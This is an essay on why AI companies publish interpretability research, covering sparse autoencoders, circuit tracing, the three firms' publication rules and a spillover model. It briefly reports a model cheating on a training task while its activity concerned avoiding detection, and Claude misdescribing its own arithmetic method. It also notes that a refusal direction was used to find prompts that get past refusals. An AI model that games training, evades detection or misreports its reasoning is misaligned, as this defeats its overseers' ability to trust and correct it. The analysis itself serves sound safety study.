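# Why AI companies publish interpretability research, and whether their reasons hold when rival states are reading

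## What interpretability research is and what publishing it gives away

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations. Its "mechanistic" branch aims to recover the algorithms that a network learned in training. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which build some of the most advanced language models, all do this research and have published some of it. They present it largely as safety work, arguing that a developer who can see how a model arrives at its answers is more likely to catch a dangerous fault before release. But the companies compete with one another, their governments compete with other governments, and rivals can read whatever is published openly. The case for publishing therefore depends on what the research contains and what different readers can do with it.

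### Why a model is opaque to its makers

Ordinary software follows instructions that a person wrote. If a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver, a programmer put that option there. Nobody writes equivalent instructions for a language model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review whose authors include staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, points out that developers need only design the training process. They choose an architecture and a body of text, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model gets good at predicting the next word. The model picks up its methods for translating, adding or summarising during training, and they are stored in the weights without labels.

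In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that when a model summarises a financial document, its makers have no precise idea why it chose certain words over others. He quoted a favourite saying of his co-founder Chris Olah, that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers are like gardeners, who can choose the species and put up a trellis but can't control the plant's exact shape.

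Asking a model how it reached an answer doesn't reliably reveal the method it used. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude, the company's language model, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers found two parallel paths inside the model, one that roughly estimated the total and one that worked out the last digit exactly. When they asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. They could tell that it had used a different method only because they had looked inside the model. Anthropic's tentative explanation is that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic some other way.

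### Features and sparse autoencoders

The natural place to look is the single neuron, the smallest computing unit in the network. This worked fairly well in image models. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found neurons that responded to wheels and others that responded to cars, and could trace how the car neuron drew on the wheel neurons. It worked less well in language models, where most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons.

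Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity across neurons that correspond to concepts a person can recognise. To find them, they often use a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns to split a model's internal activity into many separate features. It takes the activity at one point in the model, a long list of numbers, and converts it into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. It then rebuilds the original activity from that list. If x is the original activity, x̂ the rebuilt version and f the longer list, the autoencoder is commonly trained to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|fᵢ|, where λ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. Because the training favours using few entries at a time, each entry tends to represent something specific. A researcher, or nowadays another AI model, reads the passages of text on which an entry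 is most active and gives the entry a name.

According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way, some as specific as "genres of music that express discontent". Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model began bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

The method has significant gaps. Amodei guessed that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be a small fraction. Sharkey and colleagues report a test in which researchers replaced part of GPT-4's internal activity with a 16-million-feature autoencoder's reconstruction of it. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so the autoencoder had evidently left out information that mattered for prediction. The field also has no settled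 formal definition of a feature, and "a concept a person can recognise" is a working description.

### A circuit, followed through: Dallas, Texas, Austin

A list of features doesn't show how the features connect. A circuit is a group of connected features or components that together carry out a step of the model's computation. Amodei gives the example of the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In his account, one circuit causes the "Dallas" feature to activate a "Texas" feature, and another causes "Austin" to follow from "Texas" and "capital".

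*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic, March 2025) describes an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The researchers gave it the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly supplied "Austin". The model might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data, or it might have worked out the state and then the capital.

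To tell these apart, the researchers trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activity it reads, while a transcoder learns to reproduce what the network computes next. They replaced part of Claude with a transcoder of 30 million features to get a stand-in for the model that was easier to interpret. They then graphed which features influenced which for the Dallas sentence, removed the minor ones and grouped the rest by hand. In the graph, "Dallas" features fed "Texas" features, the word "capital" fed features for naming a capital, and both paths led to "Austin". The graph also showed a shortcut to the answer, in parallel with these steps.

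A graph of a stand-in is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the team tested it by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital stayed largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then ran the sentence with Oakland instead of Dallas, identified the features for California, and substituted them for the "Texas" features in the original sentence. The model answered "Sacramento", which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised how the original sentence ends.

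The researchers said they picked this result partly because it was clean. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also doesn't explain the attention layers, which move information between words. Anthropic said at the time that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Someone who read the paper in spring 2025 therefore learned a handful of mechanisms and a procedure for finding more, but nothing close to a full account of how Claude works.

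### What a company can release

A company that has done a study of this kind can release four different things:

- A paper lets readers learn the findings and the method, and rebuild the tools if they have the skill and the computing power.
- Code lets them run the method without writing it themselves, on any model whose internals they can reach.
- Trained interpretability tools, such as finished sparse autoencoders for a particular model, let them skip the costly training and start examining features straight away.
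- The weights of the model under study let them run it on their own machines, inspect or alter anything inside it, and train it further.

Other researchers can do a lot with a paper alone. Goodfire, an interpretability company, rebuilt Anthropic's technique for *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, and outside researchers later wrote *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders and drawing the graphs. Released code makes such work easier. Anthropic released its own in May 2025 "so that anyone can build on our research" (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Readers could use it to generate graphs, change the value of a feature and see how the output changed. It worked with Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, small models whose weights Google and Meta had already made public, but Anthropic did not release Claude's weights.

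The spending behind published interpretability research is most visible in trained tools. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every size of the open Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing them required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total, which few university groups could do. Anyone can now load them with a few lines of Python by following the instructions on the download page.

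A trained autoencoder is of little use without the weights of the model it was trained on, because it works only on that model's activity. Releasing the weights also gives away the most. Amodei noted that anyone who has them can simply strip out the safeguards, and Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that further training can cheaply stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Anthropic published its papers on Claude without releasing the weights, so how much "publishing interpretability research" gives away depends on what is released with the paper.

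### The capabilities externality

A capability is something a model can do, whatever people use it for. Economists use "externality" to mean a side effect on people outside a transaction, such as factory smoke. Safety research has a capabilities externality, or spillover, when it unintentionally helps people build more powerful models.

Interpretability seems especially exposed to this. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals, which include both tighter control and "improved network design". Better models are thus part of what the field counts as success. They suggest that knowing which computations leave the final answer unchanged could let a developer skip them and run the model faster, and that seeing how a model processes particular examples could guide the choice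 of training data. As of January 2025, most of these benefits were still only possibilities, and Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that the field had also produced few tools that make the most advanced systems safer in practice.

A technique that Anthropic described in May 2026 shows how safety research and product development overlap. It trains Claude to put its own internal activity into words. *Natural language autoencoders* reports several uses, including two investigations of faulty behavior. After Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the technique revealed internal activity concerned with avoiding detection. It also helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages. The cheating case is what people usually mean by safety work, but even a developer with no interest in safety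 would want a tool that finds product defects like the language fault. Anthropic released the code.

Interpretability research that helps one developer find a fault in a model may help another build a better model, and publishing makes it available to both. How large this spillover is, and whether the gain to safety outweighs it, are empirical questions on which people in the field disagree.

Publishing interpretability research can also make safeguards easier to defeat without making models more capable. Sharkey and colleagues describe a 2024 discovery that a single direction in the internal activity of chat models governs whether they refuse harmful requests. Other researchers then used that direction to search for prompts that get past the refusal. An account of what publishing gives away should include this kind of harm separately from gains in capability.

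One response to the problem is to publish by default, as academic scientists do, and withhold a result only when someone gives a reason. The opposite is to withhold by default and publish only when someone gives a reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced AI, adopted the second policy in 2018, calling it "nondisclosed by default". The large companies fall between the two, each with its own rules. Sharkey and colleagues remark that corporations, compared with academia, "publish selectively".

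### Who counts as a rival national program

Rival national programs are the readers who make publishing hardest to justify. These programs include any AI development that a competing state runs, funds or can direct, including work by companies it can compel to cooperate. For American companies, the competing state is usually China. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that democracies must stay ahead of autocracies in AI, and that without export controls on chips he expected the United States and China to reach powerful AI at the same time. He wanted democracies to have a lead, meaning the time by which one developer or country reaches a given capability before another. In the same essay he called for an interpretability effort that "spans the whole scientific community".

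A company is part of a rival program if a rival government can control it, and the company's nationality is only a clue to that. A firm in a competing state may have private investors and commercial aims and still belong to the program if the government can demand its results or its engineers. A firm registered elsewhere may also belong if its owners or laboratories are within that government's reach. Google DeepMind is a London laboratory with an American parent, so two governments have some power over it. The label also depends on the observer's country, so to Beijing, an American company that Washington could direct is part of a rival program.

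Foreign governments have already helped pay for work that builds directly on Anthropic's published methods. The acknowledgements in *CLT-Forge* list support from the German research ministry and the governments of Ontario and Canada. But few Americans would call Germany or Canada a rival in AI, so state funding does not settle the question either.

The phrase "can compel" in the definition is ambiguous. It could cover every company that a state has the legal power to command. In a country where those powers are strong, that is nearly the whole AI industry, including laboratories that publish openly and have never taken an order. Restricting it to companies that the state already funds or directs leaves out those it could conscript next year. The wider reading suits a publisher worried about the worst case, though the narrower one better reflects who is using the research now. Either way,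 the publisher is partly guessing, because outsiders can rarely see what a government has privately asked of a company.

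## How the three companies decide what to publish

The companies' rules for releasing research determine what a rival program can read. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed very different amounts about those rules. Anthropic explained part of its thinking in a 2023 essay. OpenAI included a prediction about its own publishing in a 2018 statement of principles. The most detailed accounts of Google DeepMind's rules come from people who worked under them.

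### Anthropic's three categories

The place to start is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay that the company posted on 8 March of that year. In it Anthropic sorted its research projects into three areas, according to what they are for:

- Capabilities research aims to make AI systems generally better at any sort of task, from writing to game playing. Anthropic also puts work that makes language models more efficient here.
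- Alignment capabilities research develops new ways of training systems to be more helpful, honest and harmless. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer.
- Alignment science asks whether systems really do behave as their developers intend, how well the training methods work, and whether findings about today's models will hold for more capable ones. Mechanistic interpretability belongs here, alongside red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

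Anthropic says it generally doesn't publish capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also tried to be careful about demonstrations, which can help competitors even without a paper by showing them that something can be done. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research and delayed a public launch until, by its own account, the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

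Anthropic gave no matching explanation for interpretability. It attached a restriction to capabilities research and none to the other two categories. Readers can infer a reason from remarks elsewhere in the essay. Anthropic wrote that it had focused on releasing safety research of broad value to the AI community, and that it wanted to speed up safety work relative to other AI research. It also considered how hard the safety problem might be. If the problem is difficult but solvable, Anthropic saw its job as finding safe ways to train powerful systems and sharing those methods. If nobody can solve it, the job would be to convince the world's institutions of that, so that they stop the development of dangerous systems.

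Either job needs outside readers. Interpretability matters here because Anthropic hoped it might distinguish a model that shares its developers' aims from one that is "playing along" with their tests. A company that caught a model playing along would have trouble persuading anyone without showing the evidence. But a private briefing for governments might be enough, so this isn't a sufficient reason to publish the method for everyone.

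The sorting is also a problem because Anthropic classifies projects by their aim, while spillover depends on what readers do with the results. For example, an interpretability team might find computations that a model can safely skip, a possibility that Sharkey and colleagues raised. The project would have begun as alignment science, but its result would make models more efficient, and Anthropic's own definition puts efficiency under capabilities. The essay contains no guidance for such a case. Anthropic acknowledged a blurred border only between its two alignment categories, where some of its work on honesty falls.

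Anthropic did discuss commercial value, which people sometimes take as a sign of capabilities research. Critics had questioned whether RLHF was "really" safety research, given how much money it makes. Anthropic answered that later safety techniques built on RLHF, that more honest models can help with alignment research, and that developers will invest more in safety if it also improves their products. So in Anthropic's view, a technique can be commercially valuable and still be publishable.

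### Olah's answer to a reader

In March 2023, in an online discussion of the essay, a reader asked Anthropic where it drew the line on publishing and raised two difficult cases, one of which was RLHF. The reader reasoned that much of Claude's usefulness probably came from RLHF and related methods, so holding Claude back in 2022 looked like a decision to withhold alignment capabilities research because of its side effects. The reader suggested that the rule against publishing should perhaps openly cover some research of that kind.

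The other case concerned interpretability. Hazy Research, a Stanford laboratory, had just published Hyena, a network design meant to rival the transformer, which most large language models use. Hyena was supposed to handle much longer texts with far less computation in training. Its inventors credited progress in interpretability and cited several published results as motivation for their design. Because this was capabilities research that drew on alignment science, the reader wondered whether Anthropic should keep more of its interpretability work private.

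Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah replied that he didn't think it would be responsible to discuss in detail what the company regards as safe to publish, but he described how it decides. "We don't consider any research area to be blanket safe to publish," he wrote. Anthropic weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities. For difficult cases it has a formal infohazard review, an internal check of whether publishing a result could do harm.

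According to Olah, Anthropic weighs each interpretability paper as it would any other before publishing it, though the essay alone suggests that it publishes interpretability research as a class. He did not say whether Hyena had affected Anthropic's view of the balance.

He also didn't say who carries out the review, what makes a case difficult, how often a paper fails, or whose progress counts. "The risk of speeding up capabilities" could mean speeding up every developer equally or mainly helping a laboratory that had fallen behind, and these are different risks. Some of this silence is reasonable, since a list of findings too dangerous to publish would tell people where to look. But it also means that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it applies the test it describes, or whether commercial interests influence its decisions. The reader thanked Olah, said the answer made sense, and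 was glad to learn of the formal procedure, and the exchange ended without Olah disclosing the criteria.

Two years later, Carlini (2025) gave a simpler version of the rule in *Career Update*. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, was leaving Google DeepMind to spend a year at Anthropic, and had talked for well over twenty hours with Anthropic staff, from co-founders to junior researchers. As far as he could tell, the company doesn't regard training the best models or designing products as research, so it doesn't publish that work. It does regard safety as research and publishes it, on the grounds that safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage. This version involves no weighing, and Carlini was thinking mainly of security work. He also admitted that Anthropic had given him assurances that others might not get. Olah was describing his own company's procedure, so his account is probably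 the better guide to how Anthropic treats an interpretability paper.

Anthropic still had the 2023 essay on its website in July 2026. Its practice also still seemed to follow the essay's rule, since it had released its natural language autoencoders, including the code, that May. But leaving an old page online is weaker evidence of current policy than restating it, and Anthropic's reviewers could have become much stricter or looser since 2023 without the essay changing.

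### OpenAI's prediction about itself

OpenAI set out its principles in a Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. In it, the company committed to providing public goods that help society prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. At the time, this included publishing most of its research. But OpenAI wrote, "we expect that safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important.

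This forecast is vague on important points. OpenAI didn't say who would decide that a concern was serious enough to hold back a paper, or how. It gave safety and security as the reasons for publishing less but didn't mention commercial competition, an obvious reason for any company to keep its methods secret. It also wrote of "sharing" safety research, which could mean giving results to a few trusted laboratories without publishing them. But elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI promised to drive the "broad adoption" of safety research across the AI community. That would be hard if only a few laboratories had the research, so OpenAI more likely meant to release it widely.

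Interpretability presumably counts as safety research, though the Charter doesn't mention it. But some results, such as the 2024 discovery of the direction that governs a chat model's refusals, are useful for safety and worrying for security. OpenAI's sentence gives reasons both to share and to withhold such a result, and the Charter offers no way to choose between them.

OpenAI's more recent statements don't settle the matter. In April 2026 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out five principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He wrote nothing there about publishing research. By democratization he meant, in part, getting general AI into the hands of as many people as possible, and a company can do that by selling access to its models while explaining less and less about how they work. Under resilience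 he promised continued work on alignment. He also expected that OpenAI would at times have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such cooperation would surely involve exchanging research, but possibly only among the participants.

OpenAI was once nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, because it was unsure how they would affect society. Altman now calls that worry misplaced, but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing successive systems so that people can adapt to each. Releasing the weights of a weak model is very different from publishing an interpretability paper about a strong one, but the episode suggests that the people now running OpenAI remember early caution as a useful mistake.

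On paper, OpenAI still expects to share safety research, as it did in 2018. The Charter was still on its website in June 2026, and Altman, who had promised to be open about when, how and why the company's operating principles change, had announced no change to the passage on that research. But the expectation does not appear in the 2026 document setting out the five new principles, or in the public policy agenda of June 2026, which described OpenAI's work as guided by them (OpenAI, 2026).

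### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's publication rules became a public issue in spring 2025. On 5 March Carlini explained why he was leaving after seven years, first at Google Brain and then at DeepMind after the two merged. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder since he joined, and that he had managed to publish only because he was willing to push his work through regardless of the rules. Carlini thinks that research on security flaws in AI should be open by default, and that scientific papers should contain neither publicity language nor legal hedging. By his account, DeepMind's leaders didn't share those beliefs. He had a grievance and kept the details of his internal complaints private. But he made the criticism under his own name, and it concerned work on the safety of AI systems, which one might have expected any restriction to spare.

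The Financial Times followed on 1 April with a report that drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, intended to protect the company's edge. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), citing the same report, describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement to gain several approvals before publishing. Mora writes in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that the embargo applied to generative AI work the company considered "strategic" or sensitive, so that competitors such as OpenAI couldn't profit from it. Google had some reason to worry, since its own researchers developed the transformer and the company was slow to use it.

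Protecting trade secrets explains only part of what the scientists described. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, Google DeepMind also held back comparisons that made Gemini, its main family of models, look bad. It blocked some papers on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems to avoid seeming hostile. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* similarly mentions research that showed Google's models to be weaker or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

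DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research with the academic world. ITdaily reports that it also acknowledged a change of policy, which the outlet traces to the 2023 merger. That acknowledgment matters because the report's sources were anonymous. Carlini's signed account from a month earlier also supports the report. The complaint that the change will hold back science in general is weaker. The Next Web quotes Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, doubting that DeepMind would now release anything like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, so readily. But the reported embargo was aimed at generative AI, and AlphaFold is a scientific tool that would do little to help competitors build a better chatbot.

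Anthropic's stated test and Google DeepMind's reported one would often lead to the same decision. Either company would hold back a better training method, Anthropic to avoid speeding up the field and Google to avoid helping OpenAI. The tests differ on embarrassing findings. If an interpretability study showed that Gemini concealed its reasoning from its developers, it would be an excellent candidate for publication by Olah's test, because its safety benefit would be large and it would do little to speed anyone up. Under the rules the scientists described, it might never be published.

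### Whether the restrictions reached interpretability

None of these accounts mentions interpretability, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team has kept publishing. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, posted two pieces about its strategy on 30 November 2025 and discussed them the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). The company released its Gemma Scope 2 tools that December, and Engels and other members of the team published another paper in June 2026. The team has also posted at least four informal research updates.

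So the restrictions didn't stop the team from publishing, but the evidence doesn't establish more than that. Outsiders can't see an embargo, and a paper that appeared in June could have been ready in December. The choice of subject may also make publication easier. Gemma Scope 2 studies the open Gemma models, which reveals much less about Gemini than studying Gemini itself would.

That protection may weaken as the work gets closer to Google's products. Nanda said in his talk that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards methods that researchers can test on today's systems. In an interview recorded in July 2025 with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he discussed a newer group working on interpretability tools for the models that customers use. His test for safety work was whether it advances safety more than general capabilities,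 and he didn't think it was a problem if the work also made a model better. But he was describing how to choose projects, and a result that easily passes his test could still fail a review meant to protect Gemini.

Nanda also told 80,000 Hours that it is a mistake to think of a large organisation as a single decision-maker, because different people in it protect different things and disagreements go up to more senior staff. He was speaking about large organisations in general. If Google DeepMind's approvals work this way, a paper needs everyone's consent, and one worried reviewer can delay it even if the head of safety research would be happy to publish it. A rule that doesn't mention interpretability could then slow interpretability papers quite a lot.

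The newest statement from Google DeepMind's leadership is milder than the 2025 reports but goes in the same direction. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then its chief executive, told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that commercial pressure meant companies couldn't share some things as openly as before, which he said was a shame but understandable. He thought the retreat from open research was one of the things slowing AI down, and that slower progress might be good. Anthropic wanted a similar effect when it decided in 2023 to keep its capabilities research to itself, but the slowdown Hassabis described is a by-product of companies guarding their business.

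Albergotti had often heard from people at the leading laboratories that staff change employers so quickly that secrecy makes little difference, and the companies might as well publish. Hassabis evidently disagreed, though he did not estimate how much difference secrecy makes. Google DeepMind has been losing people. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the laboratory had organised itself more tightly around improving and selling Gemini, and that some researchers thought this was displacing open-ended science. Current and former staff attributed the departures mainly to rivals' money, low morale and frustration over Google's place in the race. None of this is a new publication rule, but it gives little reason to think that the company has loosened the rule it had tightened by 2025.

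### The rules side by side

| Company | Rule, and date of the statement | Test | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capabilities research generally stays internal; decisions on all releases are case by case (March 2023; essay still online in July 2026) | Expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up capabilities, with a formal infohazard review for difficult cases | Who reviews, by what criteria, and how often a paper fails |
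| OpenAI | Less traditional publishing over time, more sharing of safety, policy and standards research (2018; Charter still online in June 2026) | "Safety and security concerns", without further definition | Who decides, whether commercial reasons count, and whether "sharing" means open publication |
| Google DeepMind | Several approvals before publication, and an embargo of up to six months on some papers (press reports, April 2025; the company acknowledged a change) | Reportedly, whether a paper would help competitors or reflect badly on Gemini | The written criteria, how many papers it has blocked, and whether interpretability gets different treatment |

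## Does publishing speed up safety more than capability?

Olah's test weighs a paper's safety benefit against the risk that it speeds up capabilities. Under the relative-progress argument, publishing is right when it speeds up safety work more than capability work. A result could therefore help every developer build stronger models and still be worth publishing, if it gave more help to the people trying to make those models safe.

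### The argument as its supporters make it

In its 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote that a key goal was "to differentially accelerate this safety work", which included mechanistic interpretability and several other projects. That goal concerns what Anthropic works on, and a company could pursue it without publishing anything. Publishing helps only if readers elsewhere use the research more for safety than for capability, which Anthropic didn't argue in the essay.

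Nanda came closer to arguing for it. For *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), the safety researchers Hobbhahn and Chan asked several colleagues that question and printed their replies. Nanda had worked on interpretability at Anthropic and then independently, and he joined Google DeepMind that year. His reply appeared under his first name with no employer listed, so it is evidence of one prominent researcher's view, not of any company's policy.

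He wanted interpretability to become a large field with many academics, including people who are excited about making models more powerful, and he accepted that "do no harm" was too high a standard for such a field. He worried about directly helping capability researchers, and gave Anthropic's work on induction heads as an example of such help. He was much less worried about indirect help, such as drawing people into the field or producing a basic insight that someone later builds on, because he thought nobody could trace those effects and that trying would paralyse researchers. He suggested asking whether a result would directly help a capability researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He also thought that most research that would do harm if published isn't worth doing at all.

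Nate Soares of MIRI, answering the same question, also wanted a large interpretability community, but one that kept its results from the rest of the world.

Nanda admitted that interpretability had so far done little for either safety or capability, mostly because researchers weren't yet good at it. If it succeeded, he expected it to help both, and to be "far better on net than most capabilities work". That is a good reason for a researcher to choose interpretability over capability work, but it doesn't settle whether to publish, because a paper can be better for the world than the average capability paper and still do more harm published than unpublished.

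A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capability, publishing must be very good for relative progress unless interpretability is unusually useful for capability. Invented figures show why the argument is appealing. Suppose a result saves 20 person-years of work in each field. If 100 people work on interpretability and 10,000 on capability, the result moves interpretability forward by about ten weeks and capability by less than a day.

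But this assumes that the result saves a fixed amount of work once. The imbalance in numbers is a much weaker reason to publish a tool that everyone can use every day, because a tool that makes each user 5% more productive speeds up both fields by 5%, however many people they contain. Hobbhahn and Chan also pointed out that most people in machine learning either care directly about better models or have careers that reward building them. A paper that reaches a wide audience therefore reaches mostly capability researchers.

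### A model with two dates

Suppose that interpretability good enough to catch a powerful model deceiving its developers arrives at date S, and dangerous capability arrives at date C. If S comes after C, nobody will be able to inspect dangerous systems properly for a period of S − C.

Publishing brings S forward by *a* months and C forward by *b* months, so the shortfall changes from S − C to (S − C) − (a − b). Publishing therefore helps only if *a* is greater than *b*, and it eliminates the shortfall only if *a* exceeds *b* by at least S − C. The numbers below are invented and count months from today.

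| Case | a | b | Adequate interpretability (S) | Dangerous capability (C) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing published | 0 | 0 | 48 | 40 | 8 |
| Large safety gain, small spillover | 10 | 2 | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Large safety gain, large spillover | 10 | 6 | 38 | 34 | 4 |
| Spillover larger than safety gain | 3 | 5 | 45 | 35 | 10 |

With *a* = 10 and *b* = 2, the eight-month shortfall closes. With *b* = 6, it only halves, and how much that helps depends on how the danger works. If each month with uninspectable systems adds some risk, a four-month shortfall is about half as bad as an eight-month one. If the first dangerous system does irreversible damage as soon as it arrives, halving the shortfall helps little, and publishing has made that system arrive six months sooner.

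Even in the case where publishing closes the gap, dangerous capability arrives at month 38 instead of month 40, so anyone preparing in another way, such as by writing laws or protecting model weights, loses two months. The model includes only interpretability. If other preparations matter too, *a* has to exceed *b* by enough to make up for the lost time.

"Speeds safety more" can also mean either saving safety research more months or increasing its rate of work by more. Suppose publishing makes all research 25% faster, safety and capability alike. S moves from month 48 to 38.4 and C from month 40 to 32, so the shortfall shrinks from 8 months to 6.4. Here *a* is greater than *b*, but only because adequate interpretability was further off to begin with. Both fields sped up by the same proportion. People who say that publishing favours safety should specify whether they mean months or rates,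 but they rarely do.

The model also gives every developer the same C, as if they all reached dangerous capability together, so it leaves out who gets there first. Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for a single paper. We have only an account of how *b* could arise and one case that people have traced in some detail.

### Three routes from interpretability to capability

Hobbhahn and Chan described three ways in which interpretability research could help people build stronger models.

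The most obvious way interpretability research could speed up capability is through a direct insight, when an attempt to make a network easier to interpret also makes it perform better. In 2023 they knew of no such case. The nearest was SoLU, an Anthropic experiment with a modified network component that made neurons easier to interpret with almost no loss of performance. Stephen Casper, another of the researchers they asked, thought that most methods for making networks more interpretable also made them worse at their tasks.

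Interpretability research can also motivate new designs, when someone uses an explanation of how existing models do something to build a different kind of model. Hobbhahn and Chan found two then-recent capability papers that cited Anthropic's induction-heads work as a core motivation, and confirmed this with the people who wrote them.

Finally, interpretability tools can speed up experiments. A developer who can check whether a network has learned a particular concept, and find the circuit responsible, can adjust the training without waiting for a full round of testing. This route is the hardest to observe from outside, because a designer who takes an idea from a paper will normally cite it, but a company that used a tool to debug its model has no particular reason to mention it.

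Commenters also argued over whether published explanations teach people to be better engineers. One took it as a sign that they do that university courses often use Olah's explanations of neural networks. Another doubted that good engineers would put anything by Olah among the ten most useful things to read. They discussed odds for a bet, but nobody in the exchange ran the survey that would have settled it.

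Hobbhahn and Chan thought basic insights into how networks work were the most dangerous to publish, because they might change how people design or train them. They saw less risk in techniques for detecting a concept inside a model, and very little in finding one more circuit. They also expected a few results to have most of the impact, good or bad. So a publisher who has released five minor papers without harm has learned very little about whether a major one is safe. The same caution applies to any single case study, including the best-known one.

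### What Anthropic found: induction heads

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that let it use earlier words when predicting later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If the text so far is A B C A B, an induction head makes the model predict C.

The simplest version needs two layers. At each position, a head in the first layer records the token just before it (a token is a word or piece of a word). A head in the second layer looks back for a position whose record matches the current token and copies the token found there. If a story mentions Priya Venkat and later uses "Priya" again, the position of "Venkat" carries the record "Priya", so at the second "Priya" the head finds "Venkat" and raises the probability that it comes next. This works even for names the model never saw in training,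 because it needs only the text in front of it.

Using earlier text in this way is called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing the model's error in predicting the 500th token of a passage with its error on the 50th. A bigger improvement means the model is getting more out of its context. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, induction heads formed in the models studied between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and in the same window in-context learning improved sharply and the training error briefly rose. To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues intervened on their formation during training, since removing heads from a finished model would have shown only that the finished model relied on them.

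"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" cites safety as a reason to study in-context learning, which makes it harder to anticipate how a model will behave after a long text and which a model might one day use to pursue hidden aims. In March 2023 Anthropic cited the discovery of induction heads as a sign that reverse-engineering neural networks was more feasible than it looked. By then another group had used the discovery to design a competitor to attention.

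### What the H3 designers did with it

Attention is expensive. Each token has to be compared with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models are a cheaper alternative that carries a running summary of the text from token to token. If u is the current input, x the summary and y the output, each step computes

xᵢ = A·xᵢ₋₁ + B·uᵢ  and  yᵢ = C·xᵢ + D·uᵢ,

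where A, B, C and D are grids of numbers, mostly learned in training. The cost grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. But in 2022 these models were still clearly worse than transformers at language.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) studied what attention could do that state space models couldn't. They used tasks "inspired by" Olsson and colleagues, whom they credited with arguing that such tasks account for most of the in-context learning in transformers. In the induction-head task, the model reads 30 symbols, including a special marker, then sees the marker again at the end and has to produce the symbol that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then a final "a", and has to answer "2". The pairs change from one example to the next, so memorising them in training doesn't help.

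The team trained small two-layer models on 5,000 examples of each task. S4D and Gated State Spaces were existing state space designs, and H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos) was the new one. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Design | Induction-head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
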